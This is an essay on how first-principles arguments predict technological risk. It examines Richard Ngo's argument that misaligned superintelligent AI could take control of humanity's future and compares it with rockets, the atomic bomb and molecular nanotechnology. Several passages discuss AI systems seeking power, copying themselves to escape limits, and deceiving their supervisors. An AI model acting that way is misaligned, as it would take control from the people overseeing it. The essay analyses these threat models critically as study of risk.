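# First-principles arguments about technological risk, and where they are weakest

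## What a first-principles argument about a technology is

A first-principles argument about a technology derives a conclusion from general laws and mechanisms, without a record of past cases. Before any rocket had left the atmosphere, for example, someone could argue from Newton's laws that a rocket could reach the Moon. The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the future away from people is of the same kind, because no AI has ever done that. Scientists and engineers routinely reason this way, and they usually test the conclusion with an experiment soon afterward. Warnings are harder to test, because the experiment would be the disaster itself.

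The other way to predict is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash from how often other drivers of the same age in the same city have crashed, without needing a theory of why people crash. Those drivers form a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to predict it from how often the outcome occurred among them.

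### Counting cases and reasoning from mechanisms

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. According to Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the members guessed that they would need between eighteen and thirty months. Then somebody asked the team's expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years. Its guess was an "inside view", built from the details of the plan. The expert's answer was an "outside view", or reference class forecast, in which forecasters gather similar projects, lay out the spread of their outcomes, and find where the new project falls in it.

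Flyvbjerg holds that when people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Hardly anyone uses it unprompted. None of the several hundred large-project forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast. Part of the reason may be the strong tendency, described by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Even people planning a railway feel that theirs has no precedent, which is a reason to be wary of the same claim about AI.

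A first-principles argument is not quite an inside view. The curriculum team reasoned from its own plan, while a physicist reasons from laws that hold for everybody. But both leave out the record, and with it the protection that a record gives against obstacles nobody has thought of. (The team could not have listed in advance whatever ate up those eight years.)

Still, the evidence for counting past cases comes from things like curricula and railways, which are plentiful. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), concede that the outside view may fail for extreme outcomes with no historical precedent. People turn to first principles for such outcomes, often because they have nothing else.

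People dispute whether AI is such a case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They grant that uniqueness comes in degrees, but they think the proposed reference classes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone could build a vastly superior AI or lose control of it.

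In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 using several reference classes. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he chose and how he combined them. When he grouped AI with known extinction threats such as asteroids and supernovae, no estimate exceeded 0.056 percent over fifty years. When he treated it as a newly arrived species far more intelligent than its neighbours, the share of other species driven to extinction ran as high as 67 percent, with a weighted average of about 7 percent.

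Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The reply is fair, but it also shows why counting cannot replace the other method here. Anyone who says AI is more like a new species than an asteroid is making a claim about how AI works.

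First-principles reasoning requires a theory good enough to reason from. Astronomers have such a theory for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small ones and can model how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can estimate the chance of a collision larger than any they have seen. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the unknowns with AI concern technological progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.

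### The six links

An argument that starts from the laws of nature and ends in a catastrophe depends on several intermediate claims, six if the technology has aims of its own.

| Link | Kind of claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is physically possible | Possibility | A known law, or a working example in nature |
| People can build it | Engineering | Designs, prototypes, tools and materials within reach |
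| It can become much stronger | Rate | Measured gains for a given effort, and known limits |
| This happens by some date | Date | Trends in performance and spending, and how earlier forecasts turned out |
| It would have harmful aims | Motive | Its behaviour, and how its makers shaped it |
| It would have the power to act on them | Conflict | What it has access to, and how well people could resist |

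A thing is physically possible if no known law of nature forbids it. It is feasible if people could build it with methods and resources they have or can foreseeably get. Something can be physically possible but far from feasible. The human brain is an existence proof, or working example, that about 1.5 kilograms of matter can do physics and write novels, but it does not show that anyone can get silicon to do so, let alone by 2040.

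Whether a technology will keep getting more powerful is a separate question, because it can work and then stop improving. People hope or fear that AI will help to improve itself, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965.

Rockets and bombs have no aims, so the last two links are whether someone would want to fire them and whether others could stop that person. The long record of how generals and governments have behaved is evidence on both questions. AI is unusual because the machine itself might have the motive, and the record of how AI behaves is short.

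The links are different kinds of claim, so evidence for one is not, by itself, evidence for the next. A faster chip may mean that a system arrives sooner, but it doesn't show what the system would do. The links can still be related, though each connection needs its own argument. How engineers build a system may well affect what it aims at, and the speed of progress affects how much time people have to resist.

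### Ngo's argument about AI

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out the argument for risk from AI in four premises. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and later worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He wrote the report because he found the early arguments less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent ones scattered and brief. For example, modern systems are trained to raise a score, called the objective function. Ngo thinks developers should see this score as a tool for shaping a system's motivations rather than as a statement of the system's goal, which may turn out to be different.

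By "first principles" he meant taking no earlier claim for granted. He called the result the "second species" argument: people control the world through their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent that does not want to obey them, they may end up as only the second most powerful species. He defended the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all this:

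1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Ngo gave Daniel Filan roughly that definition in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), and admitted that it is imprecise because nobody understands in detail how general intelligence works. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Ngo uses a stricter definition, under which the system must do better than all of humanity could if everyone worked together without other advanced AI.

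An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The system need not be malicious, and the unintended aims may be harmless. In the interview with Filan, Ngo used "misaligned" more narrowly, to mean roughly "power-seeking". The wider meaning is better for analysing the argument, because the narrower one already includes part of the conflict in the system's motive.

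Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world against the resistance of others, and it takes access and resources as well as capability. Ngo illustrates the difference with a modern person sent back to the stone age. That person would know vastly more than anyone there, but Ngo doubts very much that they could take over the world with that knowledge alone. They could be in only one place at a time, could not send messages quickly, and would have no infrastructure to use. An AI with internet access might escape all those limits by running thousands of copies of itself, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

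The four premises do not correspond one to one with the six links. Ngo's premise that people will build superintelligence combines possibility, engineering and growth in strength, so a reader who expects AGI but doubts that it will go far beyond human level has to reject the whole premise. (Joe Carlsmith's later six-premise version also combines "possible and financially feasible", as David Thorstad quotes it in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.) Ngo splits the link about harmful aims into two premises, which helps because a system could satisfy one without the other. It might have a small aim that nobody intended, such as keeping a database tidy in a peculiar way, or vast ambitions that match what people want. Neither system would be the rival he has in mind. His last premise corresponds to the link about power.

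None of the premises in Ngo's argument gives a date. If the argument holds, it holds equally for 2035 and 2135. When Filan asked him about timing in 2022, he had no strong view, and his reasons show how little first principles help with dates. The Wright brothers thought powered flight was fifty years away about two years before they achieved it. But people fifty years ago were also far too confident about how much rockets and nuclear power would do, because they saw a path and missed the obstacles along it.

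Ngo also relies on a historical case more than his title suggests. He often compares AI development with the evolution of human intelligence, because humans are the best example available. This reference class has only one member, and using it produces the most alarming of Freitas-Groff's figures for extinction. The comparison is also an awkward fit because, as Ngo writes, humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. He concedes that his arguments about the goals of AI may therefore rely too much on treating machines like people, though he sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

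Ngo and his critics agree that a theory is lacking but disagree about what follows. Ngo told Filan that people understand the AI systems they build far less well than they understand aeroplanes or rockets. Training algorithms determine most of a system's design. Narayanan and Kapoor take the absence of theory as a reason not to base policy on estimates of the risk, while Ngo takes it as the core of the problem. Both have a point, but this ignorance undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. It widens the range of outcomes that a sensible person should allow for, but does not by itself move the middle of that range towards disaster.

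Evidence for one link in an argument may provide little support for the next, as an example from mathematics shows. In September 2021 Ngo debated the difficulty of AI alignment in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI could end humanity, who was much more pessimistic than Ngo. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems early on, and Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. Such success is strong evidence about AI's capability, but because both men had already allowed for it, it gives little reason to favor either man's view of AI's aims or power.

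A flaw in one step of the argument would not show that AI is safe. Ngo says his argument does not cover every source of danger, and he mentions people using AI to develop weapons and the centralisation of economic power. He told Filan that half of his worry about existential risk was about alignment, a quarter was about governance failures related to alignment, and the rest was about misuse and about conflict set off by technological change.

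### Conditional probability

Of his four premises, Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligence, then that misaligned AIs would gain control, then that the AIs' goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. Each judgement is "conditional on all the previous claims", so his confidence about control assumes that superintelligent AIs exist and pursue large-scale, misaligned goals. He can therefore be confident in that premise without being confident that AIs will take over.

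A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Take a hundred equally likely futures, with invented figures. In 80 of them somebody builds superintelligence, and in 20 of those 80 it has harmful aims. The probability of harmful aims given superintelligence is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. The probability of getting both is 20 out of 100. In symbols, with A for superintelligence and B for superintelligence that has harmful aims:

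P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The 0.20 is the share of all futures that contain harmful aims, so it already includes the doubt about whether anyone builds superintelligence. Multiplying it by 0.80 counts that doubt twice and gives 16 percent, which is too low.

The example also shows how news affects a chain. If somebody builds superintelligence, the 20 futures without it are ruled out, and the probability of harmful aims rises from 20 to 25 percent, although nobody has learned anything about the system's aims. The 25 percent should change only if how people built the system is evidence about its aims.

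### What "weakest" can mean

The "weakest link" in such an argument may mean the premise with the lowest conditional probability, which in Ngo's ranking is the one about agents with large-scale goals. That premise lowers the final probability the most. But a low probability is not a defect in an argument, because it can still be well known, as with the chance that a particular lottery ticket will win.

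A modest probability may also be enough to act on. Ngo borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, people should prepare, even if they were unsure whether the message was genuine or the aliens were hostile. But he thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 percent, there would probably be conceptual confusions that researchers should clear up before trying to make AI safer.

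The weakest link may instead be the premise with the least evidence behind it, whatever its probability. A forecaster might give 50 percent both to heads on a coin that somebody has tossed ten thousand times and to a claim about which they know nothing. Ngo, for example, ranks his premise about control second for confidence, but he supports it mostly with the general consideration that more intelligent groups develop better technology and coordinate on a larger scale, and with the history of one species. He also acknowledges that taking over the world is very hard and that people in power tend to act when they see their position eroding. He thinks the outcome depends on the speed of AI development, how well people can see what the systems are thinking, how tightly people constrain the systems, and whether people can cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of extinction risk unreliable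 mainly because they lack support, a complaint that can apply to an estimate of 1 percent as much as to one of 50 percent.

"Weakest" can also mean most likely to change with new information, which is the sense that matters to someone deciding what to find out next. Claims about capability and dates can shift within months, as new systems appear. Claims about aims may shift too. Ngo writes that if AIs slightly less intelligent than people kept trying to deceive their supervisors, that would be pretty clear evidence that more intelligent ones would do the same. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a system able to see that deception is an option might also see that it would not work yet.

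People can also hold firmly to a link that has little support. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, few changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. They also report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

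## From physically possible to buildable: rockets, the atomic bomb and nanotechnology

The first two links in the chain are that a technology is physically possible and that people can build it. The gap between them can be short or very long. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the mathematics of spaceflight in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs 12 years later. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building machines by putting molecules together in exact positions. By 2026 a company in Ottawa could place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, but nobody had built the machines Drexler proposed.

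### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called the kind of reasoning Tsiolkovsky had used "exploratory engineering", which means analyzing designs that nobody can yet build in order to learn what later technology could do. It resembles the first phase of ordinary design work, but Vladimir_Nesov (2010) notes in *Exploratory Engineering* that it leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product.

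The engineer first picks a design that known science can analyse, even if a cleverer design would perform better. Drexler designed his machines in stiff, diamond-like materials because their behaviour is easier to calculate than that of floppy proteins. The engineer then leaves large margins, so that a part would still work if it turned out weaker or hotter than expected, and claims only that machines of this kind can do at least this well. Drexler set out the rules in an appendix to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, by Chris Phoenix, a supporter, quotes the appendix. One of the stricter rules rejects any device that would need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models.

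Setting a lower bound on what is possible takes much less knowledge than making a forecast. To show that a bridge can span 200 metres, an engineer needs one design that would stand, in ordinary steel and under twice the expected load, whereas showing that no bridge can ever span ten kilometres would require ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. A careful claim of possibility can therefore be sound decades before anyone can build the thing. But safety margins only protect against errors in the quantities the engineer included, not against effects the engineer forgot.

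A lower bound on a finished machine's performance also does not establish what the machine will cost, how to build it, when it will arrive or whether anybody will want to pay for it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Drexler's description of the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". *Nanosystems* has a chapter on routes, which works backwards from the finished factory through simpler systems. That chapter is closer to a plan, and it has the same weaknesses as the plans that Kahneman's curriculum team made. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also uses "exploratory engineering" for this harder task of searching for detailed and plausible pathways to a future technology.

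### Rockets

A rocket speeds up by throwing mass backwards. Each kilogram of exhaust carries momentum away, and the rocket gains the same amount in the other direction. As the rocket burns propellant it gets lighter, so each further kilogram adds more speed than the one before. Adding up all these small gains gives Tsiolkovsky's equation:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

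Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly (ln 10 is about 2.3 and ln 20 about 3.0). A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and the rocket needs another one or two to overcome gravity and air resistance on the way up, for a total of roughly 9. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second. The logarithm must then equal 9/3, or 3, so the rocket must weigh about 20 times as much at the start as at the end. Of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad, 95 must be propellant, which leaves 5 for the tanks, the engines and the cargo.

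Suppose engineers need one tonne of tanks and engines for every nine tonnes of propellant. A rocket with no cargo then weighs ten times as much full as empty, and its top speed is 3 × ln 10, or 6.9 kilometres per second, which is too slow to reach orbit. Building a larger rocket with the same proportions doesn't help, because top speed depends on the ratio of the full and empty masses, not on the rocket's size.

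A rocket can solve this problem by dropping its empty tanks on the way up. If two stages each add 4.5 kilometres per second, each needs a mass ratio of about 4.5. A 100-tonne rocket burns 78 tonnes in its first stage and drops 8.6 tonnes of empty tanks and engines, so the second stage starts at 13.7 tonnes. After its burn, 3.1 tonnes reach orbit, of which 1.2 are tanks and engines and 1.9 are cargo.

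Engineers could do this calculation without building a rocket, because chemists could measure the energy in a fuel, which limits the exhaust speed, and the strength of metals was known. The conclusion also holds even with large errors. If the tanks and engines had turned out twice as heavy, the same two stages would still have carried about a quarter of a tonne. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), says that engineers who studied the matter in the early twentieth century were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit, but lacked the expertise and the metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles.

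They also lacked a customer, and the rocket equation could not show whether they would find one. Armies wanted rockets long before rockets could reach orbit, so governments paid for each step towards orbit as a weapon. Germany fired the V-2 at London and Antwerp in 1944, and the Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an intercontinental missile.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons. Physicists were then breaking nuclei by firing charged particles at them. Nuclei repel these particles, which have the same kind of charge, so nearly all of them missed and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

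Szilard, who was in London, read about the speech and thought of a way around its objection. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, and so on, without an outside supply of energy.

Whether such a chain keeps going depends on one number, k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. If k is 0.9, a hundred reactions cause 90, then 81, and the chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, the chain runs at a steady rate, as in a power reactor. If k is 2, one reaction becomes about a million after 20 generations. Eighty generations are enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take less than a millionth of a second. (Arguments about AI that speeds up AI research involve a similar threshold.)

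Szilard knew of no element that met his condition. He patented the idea in 1934 and spent years looking for a suitable material. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission, and by the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released two or more neutrons.

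Rutherford was wrong to dismiss atomic power, but nobody in 1933 could have shown this by calculation. Szilard's argument was valid, but it required a nucleus that could sustain a chain reaction, and only a discovery could show that one existed. For all anyone knew in 1937, none did. An honest assessor would have said that no known law ruled out a bomb, but would have had no basis for calling one feasible.

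Physicists who had tried to design a bomb from natural uranium had calculated weights in tonnes, because more than 99 percent of its atoms are uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining a fast chain reaction. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, did the calculation for pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits easily. Fission releases neutrons throughout a lump of the metal, but they escape through its surface. A small lump has more surface relative to its volume, so it loses a larger share of its neutrons. This means k rises as the lump grows, and the critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1.

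Nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls assumed that nearly every collision would split a nucleus, and calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, a sphere 2.1 centimetres in radius. The actual critical mass of a bare sphere is about 52 kilograms, more than 80 times as much. Their radius was only about four times too small, but mass increases with the cube of the radius, and they had also used too low a density. The British committee that took up their work reported in 1941 that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms, still much too low.

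The conclusion was still right. The practical question was whether a bomb could fit in an aircraft, and it could with either 600 grams or 52 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated carefully, but they were also lucky that the question tolerated such a large error. If the limit had been five kilograms, perhaps because uranium-235 was too hard to separate in quantity, an error of this size would have led Britain and America to pursue a weapon they could not make. The tolerable error also depended on how far the answer lay from the threshold in the later calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

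Meanwhile Enrico Fermi's group was estimating k by experiment, building piles of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction and inferring what k would be in a very large pile of the same construction. In 1941 they got 0.87. Purer graphite and uranium brought it above 1 by the summer of 1942, and on 2 December the first reactor ran in Chicago, with k at about 1.0006 and a power of half a watt. The American government went on to spend about two billion dollars, most of it on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium.

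### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler has compared his critics to people who would have rejected the data on uranium-235 in 1940 because they could not believe in an explosive a million times more powerful. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the remark with approval. Drexler's warning against dismissing a conclusion because the predicted effect is large is fair, but his comparison omits that physicists in 1940 had already seen uranium split, whereas he was calculating how machines would behave before any of their parts existed.

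Drexler's 1981 paper started from biology. Cells contain ribosomes, tiny molecular machines that link amino acids into proteins, and some proteins work much like motors, pumps and cables. Drexler suggested that people could design new proteins and use them to build a second generation of machines, which would be made of tougher materials and would not need water (*Nanotechnology's spring*, Works in Progress, 2022). His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the "assembler", a device that could bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). The book also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

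*Nanosystems* replaced that picture with an engineering analysis. Its central process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine brings reactive molecules together at a chosen place so that they bond only there. Each device would perform more than a million such operations per second. A factory would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, and could double its own machinery in the same time. At that rate, one factory would become about 400 in a day, given enough energy and materials. This is why people who worried about the technology worried mostly about weapons. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the subject in about 2015, thought the technology would probably make new weapons much easier to develop and mass-produce. Drexler told its staff that grey goo could only come from deliberate design.

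The speed follows from a scaling law that Drexler gives in the debate described below. A moving part shrunk by a factor of a million can move back and forth a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery can do a million times as much work.

Living cells prove that some radical nanotechnology can exist, but not that Drexler's version can. Moriarty (2005), a physicist at Nottingham who later ran experiments in the field, drew this distinction, and *Nanotechnology's spring*, which is sympathetic to Drexler, makes the same point with birds. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but machines that flap like birds have never worked well, and aeroplanes work on different principles.

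### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible, for two reasons. First, a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need a separate "finger" for each atom to control the reaction fully, and that many fingers would not fit in so small a space. Second, the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, which would stick to whatever they picked up and not release it.

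In an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot. The molecule's atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours, so stickiness would help. Enzymes and ribosomes already do this kind of chemistry without fingers.

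Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme without water, Smalley wrote, it belonged to an area of chemistry that had eluded everyone for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a vacuum, and if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose other conditions or another product. Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

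By this point the debate had moved on from fingers. Smalley had replaced his claim of impossibility, which Drexler had answered, with a claim about how many reactions would work and how often. This was a much better objection, but neither man could settle it by letter, because someone had to try the reactions and count the successes.

### Critics who accept the physics

Richard Jones, a physicist who has written a book on the subject, does not think that Drexler's approach contradicts any physical law, but he expects it to fail in practice. At the scale of a few nanometres, heat keeps every part shaking, surfaces stick to each other, and liquids are as hard to move through as treacle. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones argues that cells make use of the shaking and sticking, while Drexler's stiff gears and bearings would have to work against both. He adds that engineers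 have no experience with such machines and that no large market drives the research the way the electronics industry drives the development of ever smaller chips. He concludes that, of the possible routes to radical nanotechnology, Drexler's is the least likely to work.

The argument about shaking is weaker in a hard vacuum at very low temperature, as in the 2026 experiments, but remains strong for a desktop factory. Jones describes a deeper disagreement about method on his blog, Soft Machines. Drexler's followers put theoretical demonstrations first and treat how to get there as secondary engineering, whereas experimenters such as Moriarty want a working example of each step before they believe in the next.

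Hanson instead objects that Drexler's work doesn't show how fast the technology will develop. He calls Drexler one of his heroes, expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong, and accepts that physical law permits manufacturing far beyond today's. But Drexler's physics is consistent with a few more centuries of steady growth, and equally with progress ten times slower that continues for millennia. Drexler nevertheless writes as though the technology will arrive suddenly and perhaps soon, and bases his fears about terrorists and military imbalance on that. The only support Hanson can find is that a finished nanofactory would do things quickly. He points out that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, yet this did not lead to the first industrial nation taking over the world.

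Hanson roughly guesses that the field came 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, with no visible acceleration, and he takes this to mean that one to three centuries remain. Strict proportion gives about 60 to 240 years. Both estimates depend on his impression of what "10 percent of the way" means, and on research continuing at the same pace. A reader immediately replied that machine intelligence might change that pace. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed an AI system in 2026 that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials, so the assumption of a constant pace now looks less safe.

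The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed Drexler's case in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, the committee found no specific technical flaw in his calculations. But it declined to rely on them, because the range of reactions, error rates and speeds that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments. Drexler, writing in 2013, called the assessment favourable, and the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, says that nobody has suggested any flaws in his analysis. Both descriptions omit the committee's main point, that an analysis with no visible mistakes can still be a poor guide to machines many steps beyond any experiment.

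### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms in 1990, and a Japanese group picked up and replaced single silicon atoms by purely mechanical contact in 2003. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thinks the mathematics in *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, but found only a handful of relevant experiments in thirty years and described the period after 2003 as something of a dark age.

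It ended with the work of CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and detects single atoms by the current that flows across the gap. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's reversed arrangement, in which the moving part is a chip with a flat silicon face, and tall molecules standing on the surface opposite serve as the tips. Each molecule is also a tool, with three legs, a small diamond-like cage of atoms and, at the top, two carbon atoms capped with iodine.

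In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the tools to build with carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They coated the chip with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms at the chosen site to make it reactive. They knocked the iodine off a tool, lined it up with the site, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The carbon bonded to the silicon, and its bond to the tool broke when they pulled the chip away. The pair ended up in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They drew an X with nine pairs, and stacked one pair on another to make a four-carbon structure that nobody had reported before.

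A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on how the surface is prepared. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the carbon transferred in only 107 of 197 attempts. The carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon are almost equally strong, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, and quite often the tool came away with a silicon atom attached, which is the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

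Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often gives the wrong reaction, which happened nearly half the time on bare silicon. But Drexler correctly argued that changing the reactants or their surroundings could fix this. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. Few reactions have worked so far, though. The company has removed hydrogen and silicon and has added carbon in pairs.

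The success rates also show how much the technique would have to improve to build an assembler. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole sequence works about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would work less than once in a thousand tries. The assembler arm drawn in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. To have an even chance of placing that many one at a time without a mistake, a machine would need an error rate of about one in six million. Even the perfect record of 163 removals is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent. (Error correction would relax these demands, and Blue and colleagues took a first step toward it by removing stray silicon atoms.) The team also stopped to take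 an image after every small approach, which is far slower than a million operations a second.

### Refuted, unfunded or slow

Nobody has refuted Drexler's case in 34 years, but that is weak evidence for it, because nobody has had the means to test its larger claims. The 2026 results rule out the broad version of Smalley's objection, that mechanical positioning cannot control a reaction at all. They do not test the larger claims in *Nanosystems*, because no experiment has come close to building a motor, an assembler or an object large enough to see.

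Drexler blames the delay on institutions, and wrote in 2013 that the greatest challenges were no longer technical or scientific. Some evidence supports him. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, set up in 2000, soon defined its field as anything between 1 and 100 nanometres across, which included fine powders and coatings. By 2015 its budget was about 1.5 billion dollars a year, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing in it. A lack of funding can delay discoveries in this field. Freitas and Merkle describe a team at the US National Bureau of Standards that had nearly built a scanning tunnelling microscope when it lost its funding in 1972, nine years before researchers at IBM invented the microscope, for which they later won a Nobel Prize.

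Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he granted that ambitious projects have trouble getting grants. The Ottawa company offers the closest test of these two explanations. Its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, was at work by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, as Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* records. The carbon paper has more than forty authors, including Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had been working on theoretical designs for such tools for over two decades. So a dedicated team with a commercial owner got results that the large public programme had not, but it needed about nine years after the purchase to place a few carbon atoms. Lack of money explains part of the delay, and the difficulty of the work seems to explain the rest.

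The forecasts have held up less well than the physics. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler plausible within one to two decades, a range that ended in 2024, and reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades. In about 2015 Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. Neither condition was met, so that forecast can't be tested. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network whose long-term goal is a working nanofactory, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to one came in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*.

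### What separated the cases

| | Rockets | Atomic bomb | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious analysis | 1903 | 1933 | 1981 |
| Missing discovery | None | Fission, found in 1938 | None known, but few proven reactions |
| Useful products on the way | Missiles | Almost none | Few on Drexler's route |
| Who paid | Armies | One government, in wartime | Hardly anyone, then one company |
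| Number measured early | Exhaust speed, mass ratio | k | Success rate per step, only recently |
| Working result | 1957 | 1945 | None by 2026 |

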